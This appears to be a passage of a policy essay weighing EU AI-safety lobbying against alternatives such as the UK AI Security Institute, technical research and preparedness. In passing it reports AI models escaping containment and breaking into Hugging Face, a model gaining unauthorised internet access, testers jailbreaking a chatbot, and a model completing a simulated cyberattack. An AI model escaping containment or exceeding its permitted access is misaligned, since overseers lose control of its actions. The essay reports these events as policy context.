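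Anthropic's reasons for the change weaken the case for EU policy work more than the change itself does. Anthropic described a collective action problem, in which no company can reasonably be careful unless its rivals are careful too. A law that binds every developer selling in Europe should help with that. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all had duties under the AI Act, and the Commission would be able to fine them in less than six months. Anthropic evidently didn't expect this to slow its competitors enough. It listed the Code among the successes of its old policy, as an example of governments starting to require frameworks, but still concluded that it could no longer promise to stop on its own.

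Anthropic has since asked for stronger laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it wants the law to require developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results, and to let governments stop a dangerous release. The Commission already has a version of the power to stop a release, but it can't stop a developer from training a model or releasing it outside the EU.

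### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, as Axios reported. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the resulting changes. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

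These changes are much bigger than adding a risk to a list, and they apply worldwide because OpenAI can't pause training for Europe alone. If EU rules had caused them, the investment in EU policy work would look excellent.

The timing suggests that the incidents prompted the pauses, rather than the AI Office. OpenAI announced its first halt about a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, and six days before the AI Office sent its first requests for information. The September pause followed another containment failure. Even without a regulator watching, a company whose models repeatedly escape containment has strong reasons to stop and fix the problem, including the risk of lawsuits and pressure from frightened customers and its own staff.

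European pressure may still have contributed. By then the Commission could fine OpenAI, and in September it raised the possibility of recalls. The new safety cases also resemble the written justification that OpenAI had already promised in its compliance framework, which explains why a model's risks are acceptable and when that might stop being true. But the framework mainly covers released models, while the pauses and reviews apply earlier, during research and internal use, where the AI Act is weakest. The EU may have shaped some of how OpenAI made these changes and added a little urgency, but the incidents were probably the main reason for them.

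OpenAI's pauses also suggest that the EU rules could affect how companies respond to frightening incidents. After such an incident, a company is briefly willing to change. If it already has a process for judging risk and a regulator that will ask what it did, the change may be more thorough and last longer. This is plausible, but there is no way to observe how OpenAI would have responded without EU duties.

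### Whether other governments copied the rules

The de jure effect looks weaker still for frontier AI. SB 53 came after the Code and has a lot in common with it, and Siegmann and Anderljung had predicted in 2022 that California might borrow from the AI Act. But Williams and Freund treat the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules alike. On that account, the laws are similar because they share a source, and California could have written much the same law from Anthropic's policy and the Seoul commitments.

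South Korea is a more promising example. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" uses of AI, much like the EU's high-risk rules, and separate safety duties for models trained above a compute threshold. The high-impact duties look more European, since the US had also used a compute threshold.

The Code's wording may be spreading less formally, through a template for writing safety frameworks that METR released in November 2025 (METR, 2025). The template drew mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter and only secondarily on SB 53, presumably because the Code is more detailed. A start-up outside the EU could adopt European rules by using it. However, METR warned that it didn't think the template was state of the art or reduced risks to an acceptable level.

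### Is the Brussels effect reviving?

In 2026 some people began to argue that critics had dismissed the Brussels effect too early. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece by an outside contributor to The Brussels Times, cited a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide. Nearly half of the companies that mentioned the AI Act in their disclosures were based outside the EU, and more of those were in the US than in any other country.

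This shows that American companies have noticed the law, which is necessary for a Brussels effect but not much evidence of one. A bank can list the AI Act as a legal risk for investors without changing anything it does, and the contributor concedes that "influence is not the same as impact". The figures also cover companies that use AI for any purpose, so they are weak evidence about the few that build frontier models. The piece adds that fines of up to 7% of turnover make it safer to follow EU rules everywhere, but that maximum is for the Act's most serious breaches, and the maximum for breaching the duties on frontier models is 3%.

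The political scientist Ben Crum offered a different theory in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. Under what Crum calls experimentalist governance, several governments facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch each other's results and copy what works, without any one of them setting the standard for the rest. Crum thought the AI Act fitted this theory better than the Brussels effect, because AI's risks are less well understood than those of earlier digital technologies and the Act mostly prescribes procedures that regulators can fill in later. Companies may also want some regulation, because it helps customers trust their products.

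Crum wrote in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and the theory has held up fairly well since. OpenAI combined California's publication requirement and the EU's access requirement in a single document. But Crum's argument that the AI market would be less concentrated than the internet economy fits frontier AI poorly. It may be true of AI products in general, but only a few companies build the most capable models, which should make it easier for one large market to influence them.

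If Crum is right, the safety groups' work could still have value outside Europe, but that value would come later and be less certain. An American legislator might copy the EU's use of outside evaluation after seeing it work. The AI Office would first have to produce results worth copying, and so far it has little to show.

Charles Mok, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, was more pessimistic about governments in *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence*. Mok saw the effect as passive, because it relies on companies and countries choosing to follow Europe. That worked for privacy, but in AI the US and China are competing with subsidies and export controls, and many other countries want their own models and rules. Mok didn't think the European market had lost its appeal to companies, so this argument gives more reason to doubt that other countries will copy EU laws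 than to doubt that companies will comply with them. Mok proposed replacing the passive effect with an active "Brussels Agenda."

The Commission has moved some way in that direction. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarized a Politico report that the EU had backed a Finnish and Norwegian plan to set up an international AI safety monitor, which 20 more countries had also signed. The Commission would have less need for such a body if it expected the AI Act to spread by itself.

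## What the same people could have done instead

There are few signs that EU policy work crowded out something better. Such signs would include a research programme closing or a national group no longer talking to its own government. Five of the seven main groups never did much technical research, so they had little of it to give up. CFG was founded no earlier than the AI Act was proposed, LawAI was still growing in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute kept making large grants after it opened its Brussels office. These groups mostly used new people and new money to expand into Brussels.

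Some researchers did change what they worked on. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald took time from their technical work to help draft the Code. Alessandro Abate now advises the AI Office, though the Commission, not the safety groups, pays for that work. The others who moved closer to the EU institutions, such as LawAI's former scholars and the two leaders of the Scientific Panel, had already worked on law or policy.

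Among national groups, the Swiss group Pour Demain has come closest to turning towards Brussels. Two people lead its EU work, although Switzerland isn't in the EU. But it still makes national recommendations, and the two French groups, CeSIA and SaferAI, still do research. People have also moved in the opposite direction. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario about the continent's future with AI, comes from a group whose members helped shape EU AI law and co-wrote national AI strategies for Germany and the Netherlands.

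Diversion from research is more likely at the start of a career, when it is hard to detect. Statistics don't count a computer science graduate who takes a fellowship in Brussels as a lost researcher. Expansion can also be overinvestment, because a funder could have spent the new money on something else.

### Leicht's case for a change of course

*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, a January 2026 essay by AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argues in detail for doing something else. Leicht uses "middle powers" to mean countries or blocs that have substantial economies but don't lead in frontier AI, such as France, Germany or the EU as a whole.

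Leicht says safety groups think the worst risks come from how American and Chinese companies develop their models, so they try to influence those companies through middle powers. Their methods include EU law, a multilateral treaty, and the call at the UN for "red lines" that AI must not cross. Leicht thinks none of these works any more. A developer can accept an EU rule while it is easy to follow, but once the rule becomes a burden, the developer can ask the US government for help.

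He also thinks this kind of law works best the first time. Mid-level officials negotiate it quietly, companies build compliance teams, and by the time politicians notice, the rules are hard to remove. The GDPR may have succeeded this way, but AI is now far too prominent for anyone to do this again.

The next step in the argument is that outside pressure does harm in Washington. American safety advocates already have to deny that they want to import European rules, and groups that announce plans to constrain the US from abroad make this harder. Leicht suspects that a quieter Brussels effect would have met less resistance.

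Finally, the work uses up capable people and credibility at home, and the movement has a limited supply of both. If safety groups ask a government to use its leverage over Washington for the good of the world, that government will be less inclined to trust them on its own security or economy. Leicht complains that many safety groups were lukewarm about building data centers in Europe because this might add another competitor to the AI race.

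He would rather have the same people help middle powers cope with AI that others build. That means defending against criminals and terrorists who misuse it, and preparing for the possibility that income moves from European workers to American AI companies, which European governments can't easily tax. It also means helping governments write serious AI strategies, even if this makes those governments less interested in safety regulation for now.

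Leicht concedes that the AI Act's weaknesses apply least to its rules on general-purpose models, and he calls the Code's safety chapter "a very effective implementation tool". But he doubts whether those rules add enough to SB 53 to justify the effort. He also acknowledges that some European policy organizations already do the work he recommends, though without much funding or encouragement from the movement's leaders.

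### How the argument has held up

His prediction about enforcement is still untested, because the Commission hasn't ordered a frontier developer to do anything expensive. But in June 2026 the US government showed how much control it has over the arrangement when it imposed export restrictions that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models and had to work out what the order meant for Europeans.

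The Brussels effect depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe and being free to do so. For a few weeks, US restrictions on Fable 5 kept Anthropic from selling it there. The US lifted them in July, so American AI still has a European market, but the episode supports Leicht's view that Europe should prepare for dependence.

Events have supported Leicht's view of politics less well. In an earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he warned that safety groups couldn't count on a useful wake-up call, because AI might go well until it went very badly. Several moderate incidents then occurred in the summer of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, and lawmakers in Brussels and London responded by demanding stricter rules. More attention to AI therefore doesn't always favor companies. Trump's rejection of global regulation in November, however, is what Leicht would have expected.

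The same earlier essay called the fullest possible enforcement of the remaining rules a "poisoned" win, because opponents would blame the safety movement for every unpopular result. The groups have asked for enforcement anyway, but so far there has been no costly decision to blame on them.

It is hard to tell how much European lobbying hurt safety advocates in Washington. California and New York passed frontier AI laws anyway. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reported that by May 2026 the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules that resembled the British approach. A safety idea can evidently be used in the US even if it came from abroad. But the British approach was to have experts test models, with no fines attached, so this also fits Leicht's claim that Americans object specifically to foreign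 regulation.

Other people have questioned whether national and global work compete. In a forum discussion of the essay, Oladimeji argued that teaching Nigerian policymakers about AI risks protects Nigerians and also gives Nigeria something useful to contribute in international negotiations. That is plausible for training officials, but less convincing for a small think tank that has to decide whether its one lawyer will work on the Code or on cyber defence.

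In the same discussion, the Canadian who wrote the opening post, *Is safe AI development intractable for middle powers*, was relieved to read Leicht. Until then the only useful career in the field had seemed to be a highly competitive job at an American organization. If many people outside the US feel the same way, more national work could bring in people who would otherwise do nothing on AI safety, and the trade-off would be smaller than Leicht suggests.

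Leicht's theory of timing is also a fairly good defence of the early investment in Brussels. If market-based rules work best the first time, while few people are watching, then 2021 and 2022 were the right years to work on them. Leicht even believes that safety advocates played a substantial role in passing the Act. He presents his essay as a guide to what to do next, and it is a much stronger criticism of spending in 2026 than of spending in 2022.

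### Technical research

Technical safety research tries to find out what models can do, why they misbehave and how to prevent it. It is a more direct way to make models safer than EU policy work, because developers can use a researcher's findings or methods without a parliamentary vote. The British testers in the New York Times article broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and told the company how, so that it could fix the problem for users everywhere.

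The main weakness of doing research instead is that developers can ignore findings that would be expensive to act on. The hardest problems, such as keeping control of systems more capable than their overseers, also may not be solved in time. Researchers outside the companies have less information to work with, and even the British government's testers don't learn how developers train their best models.

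Good research is also getting expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported that cheap tests can underestimate how well a model carries out cyberattacks, because results depend on how much computing power testers can afford. According to the policy proposals in CFG's *AI Preparedness*, Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. A small European non-profit can still do useful work on methods or smaller models, but it would struggle to run the most informative tests on the largest models.

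If a technical researcher costs €300,000 a year including computing, which is a guess, the €7 million to €16 million that EU policy work costs each year would pay for about 23 to 53 researchers. That would be a large addition for most European countries. A critic could also argue for moving only part of the money, and half would have paid for perhaps 12 to 27 researchers. However, a funder might not have found that many good researchers who lacked other offers.

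### The UK's AI Security Institute

The most impressive alternative is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in November 2023 after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind earlier that year. Leicht credits Sunak's repeated conversations with safety advocates for the institute, so it came partly from the same kind of persuasion that went into the AI Act.

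The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. It also gives more than £15 million in research grants. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million this year.

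| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | More than 100 technical staff | More than 40 people in the safety unit, most of them technical |
| Models tested by March 2025 | 16 | None |
| Access to models before release | Voluntary | Mostly voluntary |
| Power to demand access to models on the market | None | Since August 2026 |
| Power to fine or restrict developers | None | Since August 2026 |

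*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which compares the two bodies, is the source for the counts of tested models. The AI Office was still looking for its scientific adviser at the time, so the comparison favors the British institute. But the institute kept its lead. In April 2026 it was the only government organization outside the US to get Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. It found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

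Other governments also copied the institute. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) counted similar organizations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Some of these are small, but they are a clearer case of governments following another's lead on frontier AI than anything the AI Act has produced so far. The institute has also outlasted two prime ministers and a change of governing party.

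A campaign for such an institute can be a very good investment even if it will probably fail. Suppose a campaign costs €1 million, success means an institute that spends €75 million a year, and a euro of government money does half as much good as a euro given to the best research group. Counting just one year of spending, the campaign does more good than a €1 million research grant if it raises the chance of success by more than

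1 / (75 × 0.5) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 percentage points. These figures are invented, apart from the €75 million, which is close to the British budget. The sum leaves out how often a prime minister is personally interested in AI, and not many European leaders in 2023 were as interested as Sunak.

The institute had a major weakness, which was that developers could withhold models from it. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British testers, although it gave comparable American organizations access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would hold back further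 models. This would have been a change for OpenAI, which only a few weeks earlier had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on the government's AI institute for more than two years "unserious". In his view, the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and a network of foreign institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Leicht objects to the AI Act on essentially the same grounds, but the British institute has never regulated anyone. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, saw a loss for safety in general, since the British institute has more capacity than the American one.

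The EU didn't get the newest model either, despite its legal power. When its cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, it had no access to Mythos 5.1. But the Commission can at least demand access to a model on the European market. It's unclear how well this would work for a model that Anthropic offers only to approved partners, because the Commission hasn't tried it.

In November 2026, the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's approach in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). EU law already fills three of them on paper, with powers to demand access to models, mandatory incident reports and a power to halt a release. It partly covers independent checks of safety claims. It offers the UK little to copy on liability, whistleblowers or what developers do with unreleased models.

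Britain may pass its own AI law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier safety but opposes making the AI Security Institute the regulator, because the institute could lose its reputation as an independent technical body. A separate regulator would avoid that risk and make the British arrangement much more like the European one.

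For people already working in the EU, the more realistic national alternative was Paris or Berlin. France and Germany nearly removed the binding rules for foundation models in 2023, and national governments later let the liability directive fail. A few more people who knew the right officials in those two capitals might have done more for the AI Act than the same number in Brussels, and they could also have argued for well-funded national institutes. How the groups divided their staff seems a better target for criticism than their decision to work on EU law at all.

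### Preparing for AI that others build

Preparedness means reducing the damage from AI without having to change how developers behave. Britain's October package includes £165 million for a biosecurity programme that will use AI to detect biological threats and develop countermeasures, £60 million for AI-driven cyber defence, and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. None of this preparedness work depends on whether Anthropic cooperates with British testers, although the biosecurity lab will use up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

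CFG's proposals show what a European version might look like. The think tank started with more than 40 ideas and asked evaluators to judge how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each one was. The evaluators also considered how well each idea would work in five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to a "takeoff" in which AI systems automate their own improvement. CFG kept the 20 that did well in all five. These include AI-powered cyber defence, research on making models harder to misuse, and hiring experts into government at close to industry pay.

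A policy that does reasonably well in every future may not be the best one for someone worried about catastrophe. Suppose one policy scores 5 in each of the five futures, and another scores 15 in a takeoff but only 1 in the others. The first has the higher average if all five futures are equally likely, at 5 against 3.8, but the second is better if the chance of a takeoff is above about 29%. These scores are made up, but many people in AI safety think rapid self-improvement is likely, so CFG's method may discard some of the options they would value most.

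The list is also much broader than AI safety. One of its most urgent items is a unified European capital market, which CFG rates as politically difficult. A safety group with five employees would add very little to that debate. CFG warns against picking only some of the proposals, because it thinks they work as a system. If CFG is right, preparedness would have the same problem as the AI Act, since many separate things would have to go right. But cyber defence and biological surveillance seem useful on their own, so a small group could reasonably ignore the warning.

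*Europe 2031* puts more weight on strength than on defence. It wants Europe to gain leverage by becoming indispensable, and proposes that 15% of the world's AI computing power should be in Europe by 2031. Frederike's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* works out that this would require 55 gigawatts. Running all year, the data centers would use

55 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 480 TWh,

which is more than Germany's entire electricity consumption in 2024. A critical reply on a forum, *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, objects that the case for this build-out rests on assumptions the scenario never states. Whatever its merits as economic policy, it is an odd substitute for AI safety work, since it might reduce Europe's dependence without making any model less dangerous.

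Preparation also has limits. Better cyber defences would help against an AI agent that breaks into hospitals, but much less against a system that had escaped human control and could find new weaknesses faster than anyone could repair them. Leicht doesn't estimate how much catastrophic risk his alternative would remove, so it is hard to say that it beats even a rather weak law on frontier models.

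### Who could have moved

Donors can switch between these options more easily than the people they fund. A donor can fund an interpretability researcher this year and a biosecurity lawyer the next. The lawyer can probably move from biosecurity to the AI Act after a few months of reading, but would need several years of study to move to interpretability.

The illustrative model used earlier for the value of one more person can include this. With 60 people in EU policy, one more was worth about 0.017, while one more technical researcher was worth 0.04. If a policy lawyer who switched to research would be 30% as productive as an ordinary researcher, the switch would be worth

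0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012,

so the lawyer should stay in Brussels. A funder with money for one new job should still hire the researcher. The lawyer would have to reach about 42% of a normal researcher's productivity before switching made sense. In this example the field is too large from the funder's point of view, yet nearly everyone already in it is right to stay.

Moving to national policy would be much easier, because the work involves similar meetings and documents. A specialist in EU procedure would still need new contacts and, in Paris or Berlin, probably fluent French or German. Preparedness work suits people who can get a ministry to approve a budget line, though some of them would first have to learn about pandemics or power grids.

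A few people with policy backgrounds have ended up close to technical work. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, is now the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. The institute also needs policy and operations staff, so it could have hired some of the people who went to Brussels, though not dozens. It pays staff below the senior leaders up to £145,000, which is a pay cut for an engineer from an AI company but quite attractive to someone from a think tank.

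Young technical graduates who hadn't specialized yet had the widest choice. If EU policy fellowships drew in many of them, counting only the established researchers who changed jobs could understate the loss to research. Leicht says a "staggeringly high" number of bright people who want to help their home countries leave for US-focused work or adjust their interests to fit work on AI development. He gives no figures, and these people may be policy researchers rather than engineers.

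### Where the alternatives need each other

Some of these options are worth more in combination. If the AI Office insists on the outside evaluations in the Code, developers will have to pay for the testing, and a European research group could support itself partly with that income. CFG's list of preparedness measures also includes promoting the Code as a global safety baseline.

Expertise can also flow to the regulator. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested that the British institute and the AI Office could run joint evaluations of models after release, recognize each other's results and share testing tools. They also wanted the two to keep some work separate, because the institute holds confidential information from companies and the AI Office is a regulator. A developer that voluntarily lets British testers see an unreleased model may stop doing so if their findings could be used in a European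 case against it.

A simple formula shows why the balance between law and expertise matters. Let *L* be the strength of the legal powers, *T* the amount of technical expertise behind them, and suppose that

effect = √(*L* × *T*).

If an institution's effect is √(*L* × *T*), where *L* is its legal power over developers and *T* is its technical expertise, then neither achieves anything without the other. With *L* = 9 and *T* = 1, Brussels has an effect of 3. Raising *L* to 10 increases it to about 3.16, while raising *T* to 2 increases it to about 4.24. The numbers are arbitrary, and the formula is too harsh on the British institute, which has achieved a good deal by persuasion. But the AI Office does have strong powers and few people to use them, so another engineer there is probably worth more than another clause in the law.

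In London, by contrast, the institute has the experts but lacks the powers that Parliament's committee is asking for. The committee is also collecting evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain can't secure global guardrails without the US and China, so national work on a convention faces the same obstacle as EU work.
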